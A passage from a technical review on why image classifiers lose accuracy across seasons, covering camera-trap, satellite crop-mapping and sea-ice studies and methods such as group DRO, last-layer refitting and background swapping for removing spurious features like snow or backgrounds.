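Classifiers trained on summer images reached at best 76% accuracy in autumn and 90% in winter, or about 83% on average. Training on a mixture of all seasons raised the best accuracy to 95%.

Oddly, the summer classifier did better on the snowy winter recordings than on the autumn ones, but season may not be the reason. People drove the loader in the summer and winter recordings, while an automatic controller drove it in autumn, so the machine may have moved differently. The recordings are also few: 70 runs from two summer days, 25 autumn runs and 25 runs from one winter day. The weather on those particular days could account for much of the difference between seasons in the table. Most frames presumably show an unfinished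 job, so a program that always answered "not finished" might score quite well, and a change in the share of finished frames could by itself change the accuracy.

In all three rows of the table, the image features came from a network that Strokina and colleagues had trained on summer recordings, and only the final classifier was new. With those features, the classifier trained in winter was still 97% accurate in winter, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise a full bucket in the snow, and the weights in the summer classifier were wrong for winter. That fits reliance on a spurious cue better than the loss of a core cue or poor images. However, the winter classifier was trained and tested on frames from a single day, which makes 97% easier to reach.

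On the harder task of distinguishing the approach to the pile from the scooping, the features that worked best in summer transferred worst to other seasons. Features that a network had learned from the order of the summer frames gave 99% accuracy in summer, 59% to 67% in autumn and 43% to 56% in winter, which is about chance level. Distance estimates computed from the same camera pictures gave only 84% in summer with the simplest classifier, but still gave 73% in winter.

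### The same plants and places through the year

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, tested image classification rather than steering or digging. They used pictures of 258 kinds of succulent plant, taken in 38 Chinese cities over 47 months, and compared two training sets of equal size. One covered the whole year. In the other, plants that change markedly appeared in only one season. The test pictures covered the whole year. A vision transformer scored 76.0% after whole-year training and 68.5% after single-season training, and most other networks lost about 2 to 5 points.

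The loss on the unfamiliar seasons was probably larger than the overall figure, because some test pictures came from the training season. Ye and colleagues cropped the photographs to the plants, many of which change colour over the year, so the loss most likely came from a change in the core cue. Two training methods designed to discard unstable features lost just as much, nearly 8 points each. Discarding colour may not help much if it helps to identify a plant in every season but means something different in each.

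Vegetation causes similar trouble in *WildScenes* (2023), where networks label every pixel of pictures from two Australian forests. When tested on summer pictures, they scored 60.4 for grass after training in summer and 54.5 after training in winter. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas. *FCNs in the Wild* (2016) used artificial street scenes in which winter turned the roads white but left the cars unchanged. Adapting a network to the new season improved its results for 12 of 13 categories, all except cars.

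Sea ice is the clearest example of a change in the class mix. *IceBench* (2025) evaluates networks that sort satellite images into open water and five types of ice. In one test, a network trained on the melt season had an F1 score of 80% in that season and 45% in the freeze season. The researchers attribute the drop to the different mix of ice: young ice is common in winter, hard to recognise, and scarce in the melt-season training data. Scores for each type of ice in each season would show how much of the drop this explains. The networks also received the month and the air temperature as inputs, which could have contributed. A network trained only on summer images has never had January as an input, and that value alone could cause errors. The whole test set has only 20 scenes, so a few unusual ones could also affect the scores.

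Experimenters can hold the class mix fixed by photographing the same things in different seasons. *Tree semantic segmentation from aerial image time series* (2024) uses pictures of the same 23,000 tree crowns, taken repeatedly between May and October, with extra flights as the leaves changed colour. *SeasoNet* (Koßmann, Brack and Wilhelm, 2022) provides satellite images of 181,480 places in Germany in all four seasons, with labels from a single land-cover map. Someone could train a classifier on the summer images of some places and test it on both winter and summer images of other places, so the classes would be identical in both tests. Koßmann and colleagues trained and tested on all seasons together, so their results don't include this comparison.

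Even that comparison would not separate the two main routes, because a satellite image of farmland has no background distinct from the fields. Wildlife cameras separate them better, because the animal appears in front of a fixed place. According to *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), background changes at such sites can be enough to change a classifier's decision.

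## Records from wildlife cameras and satellites through the year

A wildlife camera stays in one place, takes a picture when heat or movement triggers it, and records the date of each picture. After a year it has photographed the same scene in every season, so researchers can measure how well a classifier performs each month without staging any pictures. Until recently, they mostly used these archives to test whether a classifier works on pictures from cameras that weren't used to train it.

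### Failure at new cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier to name 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of test pictures from the same ten cameras and 41% of those from nine other cameras in the region. When they cropped every picture to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping roughly halved the gap between familiar and new cameras, as we would expect if the classifier had relied on the scenery. But cropping also made the animal fill more of the picture, which may also have helped. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new cameras.

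The researchers kept seasonal change out of this comparison by training on even days and testing the familiar cameras on odd days. They did this because splitting the pictures at a single date had made the task harder, as the vegetation and the mix of species changed. The 19% is therefore the error rate of a classifier that had usually been trained on pictures of the same site from the day before and the day after. A classifier trained in spring and used in autumn would presumably make more mistakes, even with the camera in the same place.

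*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a larger version of the test, iWildCam, with 323 cameras and 182 species. Models were scored by macro F1, which averages F1 scores across species so that rare species count as much as common ones. The score was 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones, although the training set included more than 200 cameras. Three training methods designed to handle such shifts scored between 15.1 and 32.8 at the new cameras.

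### 546 cameras, a month at a time

Many ecologists leave their cameras in place and want to know whether a classifier that works in June will still work in December. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, using StreamTrap, a benchmark built from the records of 546 fixed cameras on several continents. Each record spans at least six months and contains more than 1,000 usable pictures. The researchers cut the records into 30-day intervals and merged any interval with fewer than 200 pictures into a neighbouring one. A model can train on everything up to the end of one interval and is then tested on the next.

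They started with BioCLIP 2, a large pretrained model that can recognise more than 800,000 species. They first used it zero-shot, giving it only a list of the species known to occur at each camera. They calculated its accuracy for each species in an interval, averaged over the species, and then averaged over the intervals. Its average accuracy over all cameras was 84.3%, with accuracy above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162.

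These scores show that a general model may not work at a particular camera. The model's confidence only moderately predicted which cameras it would do well at. The scores don't measure seasonal loss, because a model without local training has no training season at the site to compare with other seasons.

Limiting the choices to a list of local species also made the task much easier. Replacing that list with all 1,096 classes in StreamTrap reduced zero-shot accuracy at ten cameras from 82.5% to 37.8%. An ecologist who doesn't know which animals live at a site should therefore expect much lower accuracy than the headline figures.

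### Retraining on past months

One way to try to improve a weak model is to label the pictures collected so far and train it on them. Jeon and colleagues tried this at 20 cameras, which they chose to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy at the 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on all past intervals | 53.2% |
| Improved retraining on all past intervals | 82.2% |
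| Improved retraining on all intervals, including those tested | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy at each of the 20 cameras, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%, even though it used every labelled picture from the past and had no limit on storage or computing time.

One reason is that a few species dominate the pictures at most cameras. The average camera has about 4,500 pictures of its two most common species and about 49 of its two rarest. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to favour the common species, much as the wolf classifier learned to favour "wolf" on snow. If it learned the proportions exactly, the evidence in a picture would have to favour the rare species by about 92 to 1 before the classifier chose it. That is sensible if the aim is to get as many pictures right as possible and the proportions stay the same, but it lowers the score in StreamTrap, where every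 species counts equally.

Some of the retrained models seem to have collapsed entirely. At five of the 20 cameras, accuracy was exactly 50.0%, 33.3% or 25.0%. A model would get these scores by giving every picture the same label when there are two, three or four possible species.

The improved recipe combines two existing techniques. One, balanced softmax, builds the head start of the common species into the error calculation during training, so that the model doesn't have to learn it:

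loss = −log( n_y × exp(s_y) / Σ n_c × exp(s_c) ),

where s_c is the model's score for species c, n_c is the number of training pictures of that species, and y is the correct species. In use, the program drops the counts and compares only the scores. The other technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones, which protects what the model already knew. In a test on another sample of 20 cameras, with training on all intervals, neither technique helped much alone. Together they raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.3%.

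With this recipe, retraining on past intervals beat zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 15 of the 20 cameras in the table. It helped most where the zero-shot model had been weak, and at one such camera it raised accuracy from 55.8% to 82.6%. At another camera, where the zero-shot model was already 86.1% accurate, retraining lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points.

The remaining gap, between 82.2% and 90.4%, is the benchmark's closest measure of how much worse a model does when it hasn't been trained on pictures from the next month. The gap probably overstates the effect of change over time, because a model trained on all intervals also has more pictures to learn from, including more of the rare species.

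Training on all the common species also had a drawback that the main scores don't show, because they leave out any species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval. Ecologists often care most about these rare species. When the researchers added them to the test at ten cameras, the score of the model trained on all intervals fell from 88.3% to 66.8%, below the zero-shot model's 73.1%.

### What the class-mix formula measures

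Jeon and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to changes between intervals, in both the background and the animals. They put a number only on the animals. If p_j(c) is the share of species c among the pictures in interval j, the change to the next interval is

Σ_c |p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c)|,

and a camera's score is the average of this sum over all pairs of neighbouring intervals.

Suppose a camera photographs only deer and bears. In October, 60% of the pictures show deer and 40% show bears. In November the shares are 90% and 10%, and in December the bears are in their dens and every picture shows a deer. The change from October to November is |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6, and the change from November to December is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The camera's score is the average of the two, 0.4. A camera scores 0 if the shares never change, and the maximum of 2 if each interval has entirely different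 species from the one before. Half the score is the average share of pictures that would have to show a different species to undo the change from one interval to the next. Two cameras that the researchers use as examples score 0.12 and 0.77.

The formula uses only species labels, so a high score shows that the mix of species changed, not whether the background did, although the two often change together. If a metre of snow fell on the first of December and the camera still photographed nine deer for every bear, the score for that month would be 0.

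A change in proportions also doesn't automatically lower accuracy in this benchmark. In the earlier example with huskies and wolves, the average fell simply because the harder species became more common. StreamTrap gives each species in an interval equal weight, so a shift from 60% deer to 90% deer leaves the score unchanged if the model recognises each species as well as before. The mix can still do harm through training, because a model retrained only on deer from December to March may no longer recognise bears when they return in April.

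### How much of the loss is seasonal?

Some of the failures cannot come from an unseen season. Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 in the ordinary way on pictures from all intervals at each of the 546 cameras, so the training data covered every interval in the test. The retrained model still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the cameras. More likely causes are the uneven number of pictures per species and damage to what the model had learned before retraining.

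The improved recipe reduced the number of such cameras from 214 to 72, and most of the remaining shortfalls were small. The researchers attribute shortfalls of 5 to 10 points at 16 cameras to blurred, badly exposed or noisy pictures. At six cameras with larger shortfalls, the training and test pictures differed sharply, for instance because one set came mostly from the day and the other mostly from the night. This imbalance sometimes arose by accident because the researchers kept bursts of pictures together when dividing the data, but long winter nights would produce it every year.

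One experiment gives a rough idea of how much the changing mix of animals lowers accuracy. At 50 more cameras, the improved recipe scored 79.8% when trained on past intervals and 87.0% when trained on all of them. Raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in the latest training interval increased accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%, closing just over half of the gap. This correction changes how readily the model names certain species but not how it uses snow or leaves, so a good part of the gap seems to come from the changing mix of animals. However, the researchers chose the size of the correction at each camera by looking at the test answers, so an ecologist could not expect to do as well.

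Accuracy rose further, to 86.1%, when the researchers chose whichever past or current version of the model did best on each new interval. Recurring seasons could explain this, since a model last updated in winter may suit the following winter better than one updated in autumn. But the best of a dozen scores will be higher than a typical one even if all the differences are due to chance. A fairer test would choose the version from the same month a year earlier, without looking at the answers.

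At eight cameras with records longer than a year, the researchers also stopped retraining the model partway and tested it on all the later intervals. Its accuracy was 73.1% when they stopped after the first quarter of the record, 77.8% after half, and 82.7% after three quarters, compared with 76.2% for the untrained model. A quarter of such a record covers at least three months, so a model trained on one season's pictures did slightly worse than the untrained one. However, the figures cover different stretches of the record, and some stretches may have been easier to classify.

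The crops in StreamTrap probably make season look less important than it would be for a classifier that sees the whole frame. StreamTrap crops each image to a box that a detection program draws around the animal, enlarged by 50% to keep some background. If each side grows by 50%, the original box fills 44% of the crop. Snow around the animal's feet remains visible, but most of the white hillside behind it is cut out.

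The researchers also kept only pictures in which the detector was at least 80% confident it had found an animal. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it removes many of the pictures in which fog, frost or darkness hides the animal. The accuracy figures therefore exclude animals the detector missed, such as a moose in a snowstorm. The scores are also averaged over all the intervals, which can hide a drop between summer and winter if little changed in other months.

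### No warning before a bad month

Before the next month's pictures arrive, an ecologist has to decide whether to retrain the classifier. Jeon and colleagues collected cases from 80 cameras, half in which retraining helped and half in which it hurt. In both halves, the wrong decision lowered the score on the next interval by more than 20 points. Where retraining helped, the retrained model scored 89.6% and the old one 64.6%. Where it hurt, the retrained model scored 65.3% and the old one 86.2%.

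They then tried two automatic warning signs: low confidence on the new pictures, and a large distance between the new and earlier pictures in a CLIP model's features. Each led to the right decision 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. Because the researchers sorted the cases by outcome, these results don't measure how often retraining hurts in general, but they do show that an ecologist can't yet rely on simple statistics about new pictures to decide when a model needs retraining.

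### Three cameras in the Serengeti

A small experiment gives the clearest figures for how much accuracy a classifier loses over time at a fixed camera. In *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models*, Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues (2024) present WildFiT, a system that lets a camera retrain its own classifier. To show why retraining is necessary, they trained a small classifier on pictures from 154 cameras in the Serengeti, plus some of the earliest pictures from each of three test cameras. They divided each test camera's record into three equal parts and compared the classifier's accuracy on the first part, excluding the training pictures, with its accuracy on the last.

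| Camera | First part of the record | Last part of the record | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 52.1% | 28.5 points |
| 2 | 67.9% | 59.2% | 8.7 points |
| 3 | 87.9% | 63.8% | 24.1 points |

The background visibly changed with the season at cameras 1 and 3. Camera 2 shifted position during the record, so the new view caused some or all of its loss. Oddly, camera 2 also had the smallest loss, but three cameras are too few to tell whether this means anything.

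A classifier trained on the 154 other cameras, with no pictures from the test sites, scored 66.4% at camera 1 and 66.3% at camera 3. By the last part of the record, the classifier that had first trained at the test site scored lower than that. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but the advantage of training at the site seems to have disappeared within a single record.

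Losses of 24 and 28 points are far larger than the 8-point gap at the 20 StreamTrap cameras. The StreamTrap model was much bigger, kept learning every month, and predicted only one interval ahead. The Serengeti test also used ordinary accuracy, which a change in the mix of animals directly affects. Herds migrate through the Serengeti, so the last part of a record may contain quite different species from the first.

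WildFiT is based on the idea that backgrounds change more often than animals do. The camera pastes cut-out animals from the original training pictures onto recent pictures of the empty scene, then trains on the result. Rastikerdar and colleagues report that this beat several other ways of adapting a model by 20% to 35%. The system also tracks which species are currently common, so the gain may not come from the new backgrounds alone. This makes it weaker evidence that the old backgrounds caused the errors.

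### Crops out of season

Satellite records allow a cleaner comparison between seasons than wildlife camera records because satellites photograph the same fields all year. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a model that anyone can download. It is a version of Prithvi, a network developed by NASA and IBM, trained further on about 5,000 samples from the United States to map crops. The model uses three satellite images of a place, taken on different dates, to give each 30-metre square one of 13 labels, including corn, soybeans, forest and open water.

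The researchers ran the model twice at each of eight places, once with three images timed to the local growing season and once with three images from outside it. They compared both maps with the same official map for that year. The location, year and model stayed the same, so geography can't explain the difference.

| Place | Accuracy in season | Accuracy off season | Confidence in season | Confidence off season |
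|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% | 36% | 85% | 76% |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% | 10% | 78% | 57% |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 69% | 56% | 66% | 64% |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 46% | 23% | 57% | 52% |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69% | 43% | 75% | 62% |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43% | 19% | 62% | 61% |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56% | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| Rainy River, Canada | 64% | 48% | 67% | 61% |

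Accuracy fell at all eight places, from an average of 63% to 36%. It fell least in Thizy-les-Bourgs and Wichita Falls, where the off-season images were closest to the growing season.

Most of the loss was in crop classes, which kept only 12% to 19% of their in-season F1 score off season. Classes such as open water, natural vegetation and built-up land kept 66% to 93%.

This pattern points to a loss of real signal, the second of the four ways a season can lower accuracy. Corn and soybeans are both green in July, and a classifier tells them apart in satellite images largely by when they sprout, ripen and dry out. Images from outside the growing season show neither crop, so even a perfect classifier with no spurious features could not identify what grew there in summer. A lake still looks like a lake in February, so the model can still label it.

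A second experiment in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers varied the time between the three images but kept them all within the growing season. Average accuracy across 20 places was 60% when the images were about 75 days apart and 49% when they were about 15 days apart. Three images from the same month show little of the change that distinguishes one crop from another.

The explanation may not account for the whole loss. Winter wheat is green when most other fields are bare, and harvested fields can keep some stubble, so off-season images probably still contain a little evidence. Training the model on off-season images would show how much, just as training on snowy road images showed that they still contained evidence of the lanes. Kolluru and colleagues left the model unchanged because they wanted to test it as published.

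The errors at Urbana also suggest that the model relied on a cue that works only at certain times of year. Off season, it labelled 28% of the scene as fallow or idle land, but almost none of that land was. Bare soil is much better evidence of a fallow field in July than in January. The model could not adjust for this because the researchers did not give it the image dates, following the way its developers had trained it for crops. They mention the missing dates and locations as a possible reason for its poor results outside the area where it was trained.

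### Wrong maps that look reliable

Governments and other organisations use crop maps to forecast harvests, allocate water and anticipate food shortages. Someone who ran this model on badly timed images would get a mostly wrong map and see little sign of the errors in the model's confidence. On average across the eight places, confidence fell by only 7 points while accuracy fell by 27. At Kearney the model labelled 39% of the scene "other" with an average confidence of 77%, and almost none of those labels were correct.

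Kolluru and colleagues counted the squares that the model labelled wrongly with at least 50% confidence. These covered 12% of the off-season map at Thizy-les-Bourgs and 51% at Kearney and Urbana. This is the best-documented practical harm in these field records, but it comes from a test, and the study reports no case of anyone acting on such a map. The camera studies measure labelling errors but not their effect on estimates of how many animals live in an area.

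A different measure of uncertainty did rise off season at all eight places. The researchers ran the model 20 times with some of its units randomly switched off, and measured how uncertain the averaged answer was. This measure would be hard to use as a warning, though. At Kearney it rose from 0.48 to 0.76, but six of the other seven places had values above 0.76 even in season. A user would need a well-timed map of the same place for comparison, and would then have little need for the badly timed one.

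Mistimed images may also explain part of the apparent failure in new countries. Across 37 places, average accuracy was 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe. Kolluru and colleagues think a substantial part of this decline comes from images that don't match the local growing season. The eight paired tests show that bad timing alone can lower accuracy by that much, but they don't show how many of the European maps were affected.

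Crop classifiers also lose accuracy for reasons other than the season. Miranda, Sedona and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-to-Satellite Knowledge Distillation for Crop Classification under Temporal and Geographic Shift*, trained five classifiers on European satellite data from 2018 and tested them on data from 2022. Their macro F1 scores for 17 crops were 8 to 11 points lower than on test data from 2018. Weather, farming practice and the mix of crops can all differ between years. A drop in accuracy between one June and the following January may therefore be partly due to changes unrelated to winter.

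### Why field records cannot identify the feature

Records from wildlife cameras and satellites are the best evidence of how much accuracy classifiers lose in real use, and how often. They cover far more places than the controlled season tests, and nobody had to choose a cue, build a scene or paste an animal onto a new background to produce them.

Because these records come from real seasons, it is hard to tell why a classifier's accuracy fell. Between October and January at a northern camera, the background, the animals' coats, the mix of species and the light all change together, so the dates alone can't show which change lowered the accuracy.

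Some pictures in the archives could help separate the effects of seasonal changes that usually happen together. Snow can arrive overnight, while coats, day length and the mix of species change over weeks. Comparing pictures from the three days before the first snowfall with pictures from the three days after it would therefore keep almost everything but the snow the same. Hares allow another comparison, because they turn white at about the same time each year whether or not snow has fallen, so when snow comes late, white hares stand on bare ground. If a classifier misses those hares but recognises brown ones in the same place, the coat is the likely cause.

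None of these camera studies sorted its pictures this way. A single camera would probably provide too few pictures, since many species appear fewer than ten times in a month. A snowstorm also affects which animals move about and how clear the pictures are. Researchers would have to pool pictures of first snowfalls from many cameras and label the snow in each one. Even then, they could attribute a drop in accuracy only to the snowy scene as a whole, not to any one property of it, such as its whiteness.

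## Experiments that try to remove spurious features

Field records show that accuracy fell, but rarely which feature caused the drop. Experimenters can test a feature by stopping the classifier from using it. If the classifier labels wolves on grass correctly once it ignores snow, then its reliance on snow caused the earlier errors. This reasoning works only if the repair changed nothing else, and many repairs have other effects.

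### The Waterbirds test

Most experiments that try to remove spurious features use a set of pictures called Waterbirds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water (an ocean or a lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of each kind are on the matching background, which leaves 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 pictures. In the test pictures, half of each kind are on land and half on water.

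Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that it classifies least accurately. Average accuracy, which researchers usually weight by the training proportions, can stay high even when a classifier fails on a small group. A classifier that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy. The wolf classifier that predicts from snow alone has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

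### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest fix is to sample training pictures from each group equally often. Pictures of waterbirds on land then appear about 21 times as often as before, and the background no longer predicts the label.

Sagawa and colleagues' own method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the average error of the worst group. It gives each group a priority and changes the priorities during training:

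1. The program draws a picture from a random group and measures the network's error on it.
2. It multiplies that group's priority by exp(η × error), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the priorities to add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the error, making a larger adjustment if the group has a high priority.

Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with equal sampling and 93.5% with group DRO. All three methods used the same pictures, so the network could have learned to recognise most waterbirds on land from the start.

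Group DRO works much less well if the network fits its training pictures perfectly. With standard settings, a network trained with group DRO classified every training picture correctly but only 76.9% of the worst test group, so it had partly memorised the 56 exceptions. Once the error is close to zero in every group, prioritising some groups over others has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalised large weights. Without group DRO, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% with early stopping and 21.3% with the penalty, because a network that can't fit every picture gets the lowest average error by misclassifying the rarest group.

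Equal sampling also raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. A comparison in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this explains only part of the gain. Retraining the classifier with the classes balanced, but not the backgrounds, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 76.3%.

### Refitting the last layer

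A cheaper repair leaves most of the network alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Run a small set of pictures, with equal numbers from each group, through the frozen network and record its features.
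4. Fit a new last layer to those features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Refitting takes minutes, even on a large dataset.

The frozen layers learned nothing new, so they must already have contained the features needed to recognise the birds. In the wolf examples, refitting would change the weights of the animal and snow cues but not how the network computes them. So finding a feature for a wolf's ears when inspecting a network doesn't show that the classifier gives it much weight.

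Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on the same birds against plain grey, without refitting anything. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Tested on land and water | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

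Removing the background gave cleaner evidence than reweighting because nothing else changed, including the network. Without the background, every network recognised the birds about equally well.

In the last row, a network trained on grey pictures, which had no link between background and bird, did about as badly on natural backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% link. It may have kept some associations from its earlier training on ImageNet, but unfamiliar scenery can also interfere by itself. A classifier trained in summer could therefore fail in snow even if it never relied on green leaves.

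The birds may also be an easy case, since ImageNet contains many bird species and the networks started with features learned from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit was the spurious cue and a harder image was the core cue. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting the last layer could recover the harder feature almost completely. When the digit always matched the label, refitting still worked well if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

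Refitting the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Swapping the backgrounds

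Both of these repairs need exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, and a wildlife archive may have none. For example, if bears are in their dens all winter, the archive may contain no images of bears on snow, and no choice of weights can add one. The classifier could then miss a bear that is still out after an early snowfall.

Automated Background Swapping, which Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, introduced in June 2026, creates the missing pictures:

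1. A person takes 287 training pictures, divides each into a 16 by 16 grid and marks the squares that contain part of the bird. This took just over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these marks to separate bird from background in all the other pictures.
3. A second network fills the hole that each bird leaves in its background.
4. During training, a program rotates, resizes and moves the birds, and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

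The researchers compared it with other methods on the full training set and on a version without any exceptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the other methods.

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Mixing pictures and varying colours | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer refitting | 90.7% | 15.1% |
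| Older swapping method, with exact outlines of every bird | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Background swapping beat the best of these by more than 2 points with exceptions and by 13.1 points without them. The routine colour changes that engineers apply to training pictures did not help here (second row), which is a reason not to count on them. Combined with mixing pictures, they may have made the network rely more on the background.

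Filling each hole with the picture's average colour during the swap lowered performance by only about 2 points. Marking too few squares hurt performance much more than marking too many, probably because bits of bird remained in the background.

Roder and Schweighofer say that the method does not address spurious features in the foreground, so it would not help with a hare's white coat. The pasted animals can also look unnatural.

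### Repairs that do not need the cue's name

Group DRO requires someone to record the background of every training picture. Last-layer refitting requires those records for a smaller set, and background swapping requires someone to suspect that the classifier relies on the background. SpuFix, the repair from the ImageNet audits, requires a person to mark the spurious features. All four methods therefore depend on the inspection that explanation methods often fail to provide.

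Some methods that train without group labels still use them for tuning. Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the pictures it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. Its published worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7%, but Gourabathina and colleagues got only 71.2% when they tuned it without group labels. Tuning may also explain why group DRO scored 91.4% in its original study and 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer's background-swapping study. The original researchers used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, while Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy.

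Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, looks for the pattern in a network's mistakes. It sets aside a fifth of the training pictures and gives more weight to those where the network gives the right label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in which the features of these pictures vary most, and learns a correction to the class scores using only those directions. This raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% without group labels. A version that could change the whole last layer reached 82.0%.

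MARLA can't recover features that the network never learned, and it works only if the pictures set aside include some of the relevant failures. Wrong labels can also make its corrections worse, because they make correct predictions look like failures. MARLA corrects the scores without identifying the cue, so an ecologist would not learn whether the problem was snow or something else.

The result may also depend on the pictures used for tuning. In the standard Waterbirds collection, these show each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so a method tuned on them gets feedback about unusual backgrounds even without group labels. An ecologist with only summer pictures would get no such feedback about snow.

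Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) also avoid group labels in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*. They train a new network on altered and relabelled pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues did, but require each picture to resemble real members of its new class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 65.0% to 76.1%, while average accuracy fell by about one point. The improvement is much smaller than MARLA's, and the paper reports no advantage over ordinary training on its second set of pictures.

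### Removing one cue can expose another

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but ordinary photographs can have many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) identified one in ImageNet that earlier audits had missed. Many of the training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the test pictures of cartons do. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the test cartons, compared with 76% of all test pictures. Adding a similar watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points.

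The researchers then added the watermark to every test picture. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across the models they tested, and by 26.7 points for ResNet-50. The link with cartons doesn't explain all of this, since the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Much of its loss probably came from the watermark covering or distorting the object.

For a controlled test with two cues, Li and colleagues pasted cars onto town or country backgrounds and added a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The table shows how far accuracy fell below its usual level when one or both cues were misleading.

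| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

Correcting for one spurious cue more than doubled the harm from the other. Refitting the last layer also increased that harm, but by less. Li and colleagues conclude that the network relied more on the unlabelled cue.

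Another possible explanation is that the classifier gives leafy trees no more weight after the snow cue is removed, but snow no longer offsets them. Suppose that a wolf's thin summer coat contributes 2 to its score, late snow adds 2.94, and leafy trees subtract 2.20. The total is 2.74, and the classifier correctly answers "wolf". Without the snow cue, the total is −0.20, and the answer becomes "husky". The last column fits this explanation, since removing either cue reduced the harm when both were misleading. Under either explanation, an ecologist who repairs only the snow cue may see new errors from the trees.

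### How removal can lower accuracy

Removing a spurious feature usually lowers average accuracy as long as the feature still correlates with the label. In the first wolf example, removing the snow cue lowers accuracy by 15 points in winter and raises it by 30 in summer, so it improves accuracy over the year only if more than a third of the pictures come from summer.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removal can do harm even when the core features contain everything needed for a perfect answer. In their example, the right answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, so it contains no information about z₂. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the example:

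- Without s, the model learns 2z₁ and ignores z₂.
- With s, it learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is 1, the model with the spurious feature s is closer to the truth. When z₁ = z₂ = 1, for example, the right answer is 4, and the model with s predicts 3 while the model without it predicts 2. If α is −1, the model with s predicts only 1, so removing s helps. Removing a spurious feature can help or hurt even in balanced data, where the feature and the label are statistically independent.

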